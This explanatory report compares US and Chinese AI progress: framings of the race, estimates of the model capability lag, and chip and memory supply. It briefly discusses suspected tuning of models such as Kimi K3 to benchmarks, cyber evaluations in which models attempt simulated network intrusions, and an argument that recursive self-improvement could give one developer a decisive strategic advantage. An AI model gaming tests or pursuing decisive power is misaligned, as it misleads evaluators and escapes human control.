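# Is the United States Ahead of China in AI? Competing Framings of the Race and Their Effect on Economic Forecasts

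## What being ahead in AI can mean

The United States and China are the two main developers of advanced artificial intelligence, and American officials usually describe them as being in a race that the United States leads. *China trails US in AI race, says Bessent* (IANS) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent put China second and "trailing substantially" at a White House briefing in late May 2026. President Trump went further at a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, calling the United States "the world leader in superintelligence", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). The word ordinarily means AI that surpasses human abilities, but Trump and his officials use it for AI in general.

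Many analysts of Chinese technology doubt that the two countries are in the same race. In the Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026), Kyle Chan said that the idea "flattens everything and oversimplifies the dynamic". His colleague R. David Edelman, a former White House official, agreed and called the race largely an after-the-fact "rationalization of policy" on the American side. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Alvin Graylin, a technology executive and Asia Society fellow, writes that "a race is not a race if the competitors are headed to different destinations".

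Bessent and his critics can both be right, because much of the dispute is about what "ahead" means. The best American models may well outperform the best Chinese ones, but that ranking may still leave out most of what makes AI valuable to a country.

### From chips to national power

AI can add to a country's power through a chain of five links, and a country can be ahead at any one of them.

1. Inputs: chips, money, electricity and skilled people. The processing power of the chips that train and run AI models goes by the name of compute. China leads clearly in new electricity supply. SAN's *The US is winning the AI race* puts its additions in 2025 at more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity, against 54 in the United States.

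2. Model capability: what the models can do. A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models in existence at a given date, so a model can leave the frontier within months without getting any worse. The United States leads here, by a margin that analysts usually express in months.

3. Diffusion: the spread of a technology into routine use by firms, public bodies and households. Observers disagree about who leads. SAN reports nearly twice the American rate of AI use in Chinese manufacturing, while Minval Politika's summary of a *Foreign Affairs* article gives the United States a decisive advantage, partly because American firms use cloud computing far more.

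4. Output: the goods and services that the economy produces. Neither country has an obvious AI lead here yet. As of May 2026, according to JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026), the productivity gains that would justify American investment in AI had not appeared at the level of the whole economy.

5. National power: military strength, cyber capability, and influence over countries that depend on one's technology.

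Published comparisons tend to cover the first few links. SAN lists five measures (test scores, compute, talent, investment and adoption), none of which covers output or power. JPMorganChase uses seven dimensions, including socioeconomic and military ones, and concludes that the United States holds a meaningful but fragile overall lead. Its analysts rated each dimension by their own judgement, and the overall verdict depends on how much weight they gave each one.

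People often mistake a lead at one link in the chain for a lead at the next. *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, by Zilan Qian, a researcher at the AI governance institute GovAI, collects examples from American debate. Some commentators infer that China will win in AI because it generates about twice as much electricity as the United States. Qian argues that electricity produces no compute without advanced chips, which China is short of. She finds the same mistake further down the chain, where people take a government's stated ambition to spread AI as proof that firms are using it.

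Later steps in the chain can also feed back into earlier ones. Growth supplies capital for more chips, and robots on factory floors generate data that developers use to train better robots, which Chan considers a Chinese strength. Capability can also add to power directly, because a model that finds unknown flaws in software is useful to an intelligence agency before any ordinary firm has adopted it. JPMorganChase gives the example of Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, which found vulnerabilities that human experts had missed.

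Even with the shortcut, someone has to put the model to use. Graylin cites reports that the American military planned recent operations against Iran with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model then 20 months old, because certification of newer models had lagged. If those reports are accurate, the delay inside one American institution was longer than most current estimates of the gap between the best American and Chinese models.

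### How AI enters a growth forecast

Economists commonly describe output with a production function such as

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

where Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings, data centres), L is labour, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the relative weight of capital. The remaining term, A, is total factor productivity (TFP): output per combined unit of labour and capital. If a hospital treats 3% more patients with the same staff and equipment, its TFP has risen by 3%. Building a data centre raises K. Using AI to get more from existing workers and machines raises A, and this is the channel through which most forecasters bring AI into their figures.

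A forecast of higher output can describe a level effect, which is a one-time rise in GDP spread over some years, or a growth effect, which is a lasting rise in the yearly growth rate. If AI makes GDP 7% higher after ten years than it would otherwise have been, that is about 0.7 percentage points of extra growth a year. The extra growth continues after that if it is a growth effect, but if it is a level effect, it stops and GDP stays 7% above its old path.

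| Years after the start | GDP above the path without AI: level effect | GDP above the path without AI: growth effect |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7% | 7% |
| 20 | 7% | 14.5% |
| 30 | 7% | 22.5% |

The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of what a lead is worth. Suppose two countries both obtain the 7% level effect, but one starts six months late. While the gain is building up, the later country's GDP is about 0.35% lower than if it had started on time. The shortfall disappears half a year after the tenth year. If both countries instead obtain the lasting growth effect, the shortfall stays at about 0.35%. A six-month lag becomes a large economic gap only if the lag itself widens or the leader uses its head start to hold the other country back.

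### Three framings of the competition

Proponents of the frontier-race framing think the country with the most capable models wins, because capability brings economic and military power. Bessent expressed this view on 8 September 2026, when he said, "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this," as quoted in The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*. Leaders of AI companies make a more political case. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both say that a more democratic world depends on democracies developing artificial general intelligence before authoritarian states do.

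Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work humans do. Definitions vary, which matters if AGI is supposed to be a finish line. Chan describes it as systems that can do basically any cognitive task people can do. Graylin defines it as AI with the intelligence of an average person, enough to replace white-collar workers. Edelman thinks one could argue that some form of AGI already exists.

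Graylin lays out the frontier-race argument, which he rejects, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*. In this argument, a developer reaches AGI, which then takes over the work of improving AI and does it at machine speed (recursive self-improvement). Superintelligence follows quickly and gives its owner a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. On this account, a lead of a few months could decide the race, because the leader's progress accelerates before the follower's does. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts how these ideas became popular in Washington after ChatGPT appeared.

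Graylin points out that the American nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. That shows that rivals copy, but the argument he disputes requires only a short window in which the leader can act. His stronger objection is that, however intelligent a system is, new knowledge requires data, tools and physical tests, which take time. If he is right, the acceleration is slower than the argument assumes, and a follower a few months behind has a chance to respond.

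The deployment framing treats diffusion as decisive, so the country that uses AI most widely and cheaply gains most, even if its models are slightly weaker. Chan is its best-known advocate among the Brookings scholars. He describes China as "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled", meaning that its leaders take AI very seriously as a tool for factories, hospitals and public services but don't organise policy around AGI. In Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, he divides Chinese efforts into efficiency, adoption and physical integration (putting AI into robots, vehicles and other machines).

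This case rests largely on price and on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Edelman compares using a closed model to eating in a restaurant and using an open one to having the recipe, though developers of open models often keep their training data private. American companies have told him privately that they are uneasy about Chinese open models but will use them, at about 5% of the cost of American ones, for work that needs nothing close to AGI. This evidence is anecdotal, but firms do face this choice, because for many tasks they gain nothing from a slightly more capable model.

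Someone can accept the deployment framing and still care about the frontier. Chan wants the United States to keep its lead in narrow areas such as cyber capabilities, and Edelman would bet on the United States for pure innovation. But both dispute that a lead in models carries over to the rest of the economy without further effort.

Graylin advocates the no-race framing, in which a US–China race to AGI is mainly an American story with no agreed finish line. He considers no single link decisive, because AI development is continuous and several countries can gain from it at once. In practice, this framing overlaps with the diffusion framing, since Graylin relies heavily on diffusion and Chan also rejects the idea of a single race.

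The no-race position makes two separate claims, one of which is about China's intentions. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) calls the story of an escalating race "powerful, yet misleading", and *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes an argument that the real AGI race is between companies based mostly in the United States. But American Affairs notes that the chief executives of the Chinese developers Moonshot and Zhipu have both declared AGI to be their mission. In September 2026 a top Chinese official presented AI as the main battleground of the rivalry with the United States, according to Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026). Edelman, despite his doubts about the race story, thinks racing is "more baked into the dynamic in China" than in America. The claim that China is not competing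 is therefore too strong. The evidence better fits the narrower claim that Beijing has not built its national policy around reaching AGI first. That could change, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that China may feel compelled to race if the race narrative takes hold.

The other claim, that no threshold exists beyond which the leader wins, matters more. If there is such a threshold, the first country to cross it gains the advantage whether or not its rival was trying to reach it, so China would have reason to worry even if it had no interest in AGI. If there is no threshold, neither country can win the race, even if both governments believe in it.

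### Main events since 2017

- 2017: China's government published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, with the goal of making the country the world's primary AI innovation centre by 2030.
- November 2022: The American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chatbot that brought large language models to a mass public.
- January 2025: The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model whose performance and training efficiency revealed a far narrower gap than many had expected, in JPMorganChase's assessment.
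- July 2025: The Trump administration published an AI Action Plan with "Winning the Race" in its title.
- August 2025: China's government issued AI Plus, its plan to spread AI through the economy.
- July 2026: Kimi K3, from the Beijing startup Moonshot AI, reached third place in the ranking by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and newer American models had pushed it down to ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).
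- 8 September 2026: Three American security agencies accused Chinese developers of large-scale distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model.
- September 2026: Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington and agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).
- 19 November 2026: The two leaders met again in Shenzhen and agreed, by Bessent's account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI.
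- Late November 2026: After the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on renting compute to Chinese firms, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reported that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind.

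## How far Chinese models trail American ones

The capability lag is the time between a US model reaching a level of measured ability and the first Chinese model reaching it. Independent testers' estimates for 2026 mostly fall between four and eight months, while commentators' estimates range from two to nine. In October 2026, newspapers reported a gap of about 3%, which can't be compared directly with estimates in months. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how analysts calculate the lag.

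### How to measure a lag

No single test can do the job. Developers report different benchmarks (standard sets of tasks), and a benchmark stops being informative once every good model scores close to 100%. Evaluators therefore borrow item response theory from educational testing, where it serves to estimate from one table of answers both how able each student is and how hard each question is. In the simplest version,

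P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

where P is the probability that a model completes a task, θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. If the two are equal, the model succeeds half the time. A computer searches for the values of θ and δ that best fit the actual results. Because the method estimates difficulty too, two models can be on the same scale even if they took partly different tests.

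Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, uses a version of this method for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines several dozen benchmarks. On this scale Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, scores 130, and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Epoch then calculates the lag in three steps:

1. On a given day, take the highest score that any Chinese model has reached.
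2. Find the last day on which the best American model was no better than that, treating scores within one point of each other as equal.
3. Count the time between the two dates.

Epoch found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14, across every day since 2023 on which both countries had a score. Every model at the frontier in that time was American. On 17 December 2025, for example, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max was among the best Chinese models, with a score of 145.3. American models had passed that level on 16 April, when OpenAI released o3, which scores 146.8. No Chinese model had yet overtaken o3, so the lag was eight months. These figures cover models released by December 2025.

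A lag of this kind grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model appears, and then it drops suddenly, so a measurement taken just after a Chinese release will be lower than one taken just before. Analysts can avoid this by fitting a trend line through each country's best models and measuring the distance between the lines, but a trend line can hide a real, sudden change in the pace of progress.

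All of these methods measure how long ago American models were where Chinese models are now. Forecasting how long China will need to reach today's American level can give quite a different answer. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) used fitted ECI trend lines to estimate that Chinese models were at the level American models had reached about six months before July 2026. On the same trends, Chinese models would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview only in March 2027, 11 months after its launch.

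### The American government's tests

The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has run the most detailed outside tests of Chinese models. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro soon after the model was released in April 2026 and found it about as capable as GPT-5, which put it about eight months behind the leading American models (CAISI, 2026). In DeepSeek's own results, V4 matched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old.

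The same model can be two months behind or eight, depending on which benchmarks are used. The table gives some of CAISI's scores for V4, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) released in June.

| Benchmark | Task | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 | School competition mathematics | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 96% | 90% | 91% |
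| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing reported faults in public software | 81% | 74% | 75% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71% | 32% | 39% |
| PortBench (not public) | Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 44% | 42% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract puzzles | 79% | 46% | not in the results |

CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results and gave each of its five subject areas equal weight. On its combined scale, where 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten, GPT-5.5 scores 1260 and V4 scores 800. That 460-point difference means GPT-5.5's odds of success are about 14 times V4's. On a task where V4 has an even chance, GPT-5.5 would be expected to succeed about 93% of the time. An evaluator who used only the top half of the table would instead conclude that China had nearly caught up.

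CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) matched the model's overall ability to that of GPT-5.2 (December 2025) and its cyber ability to that of Opus 4.6 (February 2026). GLM-5.2 was released on 16 June, about six months behind overall and four months behind in cyber. Z.ai had claimed that the model ranked between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding. An earlier CAISI evaluation (2025) found Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking to be the most capable Chinese model of November 2025, but still behind the leading American models.

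CAISI isn't neutral. NIST, the standards agency that houses it, describes it as a key part of NIST's efforts to "secure and advance American leadership in AI". Outsiders also can't check PortBench, because CAISI keeps the tasks secret so that nobody can train on them. But CAISI's estimate that V4 trails American models by eight months is close to Epoch's seven-month average, and CAISI reproduced the Chinese developers' own scores on some public tests.

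### Turning scores into months

Dividing the gap in points by the yearly rise in the best American score gives the lag in years. Epoch AI estimates that this score has risen by 14 ECI points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before they answer). At that rate, rounded to 15, a gap of 7.5 points is a lag of six months. At six points a year, Epoch's rate for models without reasoning, the same gap would be a lag of 15 months.

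In the December 2025 example, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0, which was 8.7 points above Qwen3-Max. At 14 points a year, that lead is about seven and a half months, close to the eight months calculated from the dates.

The two methods don't always give such similar results. Epoch AI also compares open-weight models with closed ones, and found an average gap of eight points and four months in the first part of 2026. At 14 points a year, eight points should be nearly seven months. The estimates probably differ because the frontier rises in jumps. When an American company releases a much better model, the gap in points widens that day, but the lag in months only starts to grow then.

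A percentage gap is harder to convert into months, because the answer depends on how fast the best American score is rising. The 3% figure comes from a Bloomberg report carried by The Business Times as *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). Analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence compared the top scores on one leaderboard, LiveBench, where Anthropic's best model scored 83.4 and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1. The difference is 2.3 points, or 2.8% of the higher score. If the best American score on LiveBench were rising by one point a month, DeepSeek would be a little over two months behind, but at a quarter of a point a month it would be about nine months behind.

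The size of a percentage gap also depends on where the scale starts. The 8.7-point gap in December 2025 was 5.7% of Gemini 3 Pro's score. If Epoch added 100 points to every model's score, the same gap would be 3.4%, though the models would be unchanged. LiveBench has a natural zero, but the percentage gap still depends on whether one counts successes or failures. If its scores are read as percentages of the available marks, DeepSeek's model lost about 14% more marks than Anthropic's.

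Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 15% earlier in 2026 and 9% in May. It fell to 6% in June, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). Chinese models clearly improved on the LiveBench leaderboard, but the gap may have narrowed partly because scores near the top of a scale have less room to differ. Only three of its top 15 models were Chinese in September, and Robert Lea, the analyst responsible for the figure, warned that such rankings shift.

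A lag can also be expressed in terms of time horizon, which is how long a human would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. In software work, scaling01 estimates that this horizon doubles about every four months. A six-month lag is one and a half doublings, so American models' horizon would be about 2.8 times (2^1.5) as long as that of Chinese models. When American models reach ten hours, Chinese ones would be at about three and a half. This assumes that Chinese models follow the same path six months later, which nobody has established for every kind of work.

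### Kimi K3 in July 2026

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and within days some observers were describing near-parity. Chow (2026) wrote in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that the American lead had "seemingly shrunk from months to weeks" after new models from Moonshot and Alibaba. The article appeared in the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns. The most visible evidence of near-parity was K3's third place on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index.

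In that ranking, K3 scored between Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, which had come out 49 and 37 days earlier, so the blogger scaling01 calculated a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months. But scaling01 also estimated K3's ECI score at 155.5, between two earlier OpenAI models, which gives a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months. The ECI estimate was unofficial and based on the first available results, with a margin of error of a few points.

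K3 looks weaker on the ECI than on the Artificial Analysis index because the two give weight to different skills. Short coding problems and tasks for AI agents make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, by scaling01's count, and K3 was strong at both. In Epoch's testing on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it still trailed the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro. Moonshot's own list of 35 benchmarks had no cyber tests and little mathematics. K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them but Fable 5 on only 12, so it didn't match the best American model even on the benchmarks Moonshot selected.

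Cyber tests showed a wider gap. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint evaluation by Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, had K3 attempt a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, while the strongest American models reached 28.5 and GLM-5.2 reached 11. In a separate test with 41 software flaws, the leading American models gained the ability to run arbitrary code in 20 cases on average, while K3 did so in none. The institutes called these results preliminary and did not estimate a lag in months.

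In *Import AI 465*, Jack Clark (2026) suspected that Moonshot had tuned K3 to the benchmarks at the expense of more general ability. Clark co-founded Anthropic, a direct competitor of Moonshot, but K3's uneven results are consistent with his suspicion. They are also consistent with Moonshot having concentrated on the coding work customers pay for. K3 matched Fable 5 at writing efficient code for AI chips and came first in a ranking of web-page design.

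K3 did not keep its third place. By late November, Tom's Hardware put Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 on the same index and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 47. Artificial Analysis had by then changed its methodology in a way that disadvantaged Chinese models, which accounts for some of the 18-point gap. The parity people saw in July also depended on the choice of tests.

### Why the published figures differ

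Public debate mixes measurements of this kind with personal estimates. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that in June David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, put the American lead at six to nine months. Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution gives the same range in The Freedom Frequency. In China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University says that before DeepSeek's breakthrough the gap was two or three years, and that it is now two or three months. His earlier figure is hard to reconcile with Epoch's data, in which the lag never exceeded 14 months.

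Other estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones. Mozilla published an estimate in September that put China's open-weight models four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch, found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model in cybersecurity, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Tom's Hardware later presented this as a gap in general intelligence, although it covers only cybersecurity.

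| Source | Date | What it compares | Basis | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Models to December 2025 | Best Chinese and best American models | ECI | 7 months on average, range 4–14 |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the US frontier | Benchmarks in five areas | About 8 months |
| Axios, quoting Sacks | June 2026 | The two countries | Personal estimate | 6–9 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and earlier US models | Matched ability, then release dates | About 6 months; 4 in cyber |
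| scaling01 | July 2026 | Kimi K3 and earlier US models | Artificial Analysis index | 1.2–1.6 months |
| scaling01 | July 2026 | Kimi K3 and earlier US models | Unofficial ECI score | 4.4–5.3 months |
| Tom's Hardware, on Mozilla | September 2026 | Chinese open-weight models and the US frontier | Mozilla report | About 4 months |
| The Business Times | October 2026 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Anthropic's best | LiveBench | 3%, with no period of time |
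| China Daily, quoting Zhang | October 2026 | The two countries | Personal estimate | 2–3 months |
| Barry | Autumn 2026 | GLM-5.3 and closed models | Cyber tasks only | 6–7 months |
| The Freedom Frequency | Late 2026 | Leading laboratories in each country | Personal estimate | 6–9 months |

People who argue that China has nearly caught up often cite Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field. Axios takes the 2026 edition as a sign that Chinese models have largely erased the American advantage in quality. Similar quality is compatible with a lag of several months. When models improve quickly, two products can seem almost equally good to a user even if one reached that standard half a year earlier.

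Testers who covered many subjects and included some tasks that developers couldn't have prepared for found that Chinese models trailed American ones by six to eight months. Shorter figures tend to come from developers' own results, from indexes weighted heavily towards coding, or from individuals who don't give a method. Qian complains that the perception of China "catching up" persists whatever the evaluations find. That is a fair description of July 2026, although scaling01's ECI estimate suggests that K3 did reduce the lag somewhat.

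### Weaknesses in the measurements

Developers can train for benchmarks, and Chinese developers have an obvious reason to do so. In CAISI's software tests, GLM-5.2 is only six points behind GPT-5.5 on the public SWE-Bench Verified, but 36 points behind on the secret PortBench. Training on the public test would produce this pattern, but so would a difference in difficulty, because a harder test better separates good models from very good ones.

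American companies also tune their models to benchmarks. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* describes subtle tuning as standard practice across the industry, with many companies buying training data for the tests on which they are behind. If all companies inflate their scores equally, the lag in scores hardly changes. CAISI's results for V4 suggest that the inflation isn't equal, but they cover one model and only a few secret tests.

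Testers can also underestimate a model they don't know well, and such errors make Chinese models look further behind than they are. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without a special prompt from Z.ai. In the network attack, K3 could use at most 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models process), and such limits disadvantage models that need many tokens to reach an answer.

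However, the true lag may be longer than public models suggest, because laboratories also have unreleased models. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its launch on 7 April. scaling01 thinks that more thorough safety testing in the United States could add about a month to the true lag. Chinese companies presumably have unreleased models as well, so the full six weeks shouldn't be added to the public figure. The correction matters mainly for judging what a laboratory can do with its own best model, since a customer such as a factory owner can only use models that are on sale.

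Comparing open-weight models with closed ones is a rough substitute for comparing China with the United States. Epoch notes that its US–China gap closely resembles its open–closed gap, since nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the American frontier is closed. But the open-weight category can include American models, and it leaves out closed Chinese ones such as Qwen3-Max. If an American company released a strong open-weight model, the open–closed gap would shrink even if Chinese models had not improved.

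### The lag since 2023

Measured in months, Chinese models trail American ones by less than they did in early 2024. The lag peaked at 14 months in May 2024, just before a Chinese model overtook the original GPT-4 on Epoch's index, and was about eight months at the end of 2025. In 2026, the lag at the time of a major Chinese release fell from eight months for DeepSeek V4 in April to six for GLM-5.2 in June and about five for Kimi K3 in July. The Kimi K3 figure comes from an unofficial calculation using a different index, but the lag probably did shrink over these releases.

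Chinese models also became more useful in practice. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, August 2026) says that nobody had done economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1 in early 2025, while GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding tasks that earn Anthropic its revenue. "Nobody" is surely an exaggeration. A model can also become useful without reducing the time by which it trails its rivals.

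The gap doesn't seem to have kept narrowing into the autumn, when American companies released several stronger models. Tom's Hardware reported a lag of up to nine months in November, but this was a projection that no broad measurement has yet confirmed. The lag probably fell sharply during 2024 and has since moved between roughly four and nine months, with no clear trend. In September, Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University called the gap "narrow and fragile" in ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). It does seem fragile, since one release on either side can change it by months.

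The gap in ability, measured in ECI points, appears to have widened while the lag in months was falling. A Chinese model overtook the original GPT-4, which scores 125.8, a month before Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out, which scores 130. A Chinese model at GPT-4's level was therefore about four points behind. By December 2025 the gap was 8.7 points. Each score has a margin of error of several points, so the exact ratio between the two gaps means little.

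The gap in ability can widen even when the lag in months does not, because American progress has sped up. Epoch AI found that the best score has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before, so each month of lag now represents nearly twice as much ability. The gap also widens when ability is measured by time horizon, the length of the tasks a model can handle. If Chinese models stay six months behind and time horizons double every four months, the American limit is always about 2.8 times the Chinese one. When the American limit is one hour, the Chinese limit is 21 minutes, a difference of 39 minutes. When the American limit reaches a 40-hour working week, the Chinese limit is about 14 hours, a difference of more than three working days.

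## Chips, money, power and people behind the gap

Chinese developers have far less computing power than American ones, and this shortage is their biggest constraint today. China has more electricity and produces more top AI researchers, but neither can make up for the missing chips. How long the American lead lasts therefore depends mainly on how many advanced chips China can make, buy or rent, and on how much its developers can do with fewer.

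### Where the chips go

Epoch AI used customs records and domestic production data to estimate where the world's AI chips end up. Its *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the computing power supplied since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. The American share rose from 60–63% a year in 2022 to 2024 to about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Epoch's yearly figures as reported by Banyan Hill, an investment newsletter.

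China does better in a simple count, with 18% of the chips. But chips differ so much in power that analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. They divide a chip's peak operations per second by those of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Epoch and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* both use this method. Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 950DT, performs about half as many operations per second as an H100, so it counts as 0.5. If China has 18% of the chips but only 10% of the computing power, its average chip is about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere.

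Estimates of China's share of the world's AI computing power depend on what they count. Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, but that excludes smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts smuggled chips at 660,000 H100-equivalents by the same date, about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's. Together the figures come to roughly 8%, which fits the estimate from customs records. An older Epoch AI count, which covered only large computer clusters, put China's share at 15% in May 2025. Federal Reserve staff (2026), who used Epoch's cluster data, treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds because so little is public.

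The smuggling estimate is the least certain of these. Epoch's 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, mainly because nobody knows what proportion of smuggling is detected. At the top of that range, most of China's AI computing power would come from smuggled chips. Trade records provide some independent support for large flows. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

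The United States leads in buying and designing chips more than in making them, since Taiwan's TSMC manufactures Nvidia's processors. Epoch estimates that the Chinese economy is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the American one. But a crisis over Taiwan could hurt American AI more than Chinese AI, because the United States receives most of the new chips.

### Huawei's output and the shortage of memory

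Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to produce 1.5 million of them in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025. It expects Nvidia to produce 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also much more powerful, so Huawei's would provide less than 4% as much computing power in total (880,000 H100-equivalents against 23 million). The Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, cites an even lower estimate, which puts Huawei at 1–2% of American output. Broadcom, another American supplier, shipped two million H100-equivalents of the chips it makes for Google in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

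Huawei's immediate problem is memory. An AI chip consists of a logic part, which does the calculations, and memory, which holds the data. The logic sits idle if data arrives too slowly, so leading chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is built from stacked layers of memory. Chinese companies have only begun to produce HBM in quantity.

| Chip | Likely source of its memory | Units in 2026 |
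|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower ordinary memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled Samsung HBM, plus HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Only 16% of these chips use Chinese HBM. Chinese firms bought more than ten million foreign stacks before the United States restricted HBM sales in December 2024, and Epoch expects this stockpile to run out in 2026.

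Epoch's forecast for later years assumes that Huawei has only Chinese HBM. It multiplies two ratios, which are Nvidia's advantage in usable memory and its advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory:

- 2026: 73 × 2.7 ≈ 200
- 2028: 11 × 9 ≈ 100

The memory gap shrinks quickly as Chinese production grows, but Nvidia's chips improve faster than Huawei's, so Huawei still produces about 1% of Nvidia's output in 2028. American controls on chipmaking machines explain much of Huawei's lag. SMIC, the Chinese company that makes Huawei's chips, lacks the most advanced machines, so it fits about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC. Epoch expects that ratio to persist through 2030.

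*Escape Velocity*, from the consultancy Futurum, is more optimistic about China and projects that it will stop depending on foreign suppliers of advanced memory (HBM) by 2028. But more memory wouldn't be enough to close the gap. In Epoch's optimistic scenario, Chinese HBM production grows 18-fold by the end of 2030 and Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year, still only 12–18% of what Epoch expects from Nvidia in 2028. Other Chinese chip designers, such as Cambricon and Alibaba, compete with Huawei for the same memory, which limits how much they add to the total. All these forecasts would be wrong if China developed advanced chipmaking machines sooner than expected, or if memory became less important for running models.

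Peak speed also overstates how well Huawei's chips perform in practice, because Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they couldn't complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by the delivery company Meituan that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. If the claim holds up, large training runs on Chinese hardware are now possible, though probably at a higher cost.

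Huawei's strongest response is to connect more chips. It plans to link up to 8,192 in one system, compared with Nvidia's 72. But chips far apart in such a system communicate more slowly, and Huawei hasn't published the figures needed to judge how well the system works. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre.

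### Export controls and the H200

American export controls work mainly through licences. A company that wants to send China an AI chip above a certain performance level needs a licence from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The department introduced these limits in October 2022 and tightened them a year later. Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to stay within them, but in April 2025 the department began requiring a licence for the H20 too. It relented in July, but China then restricted imports of the chip.

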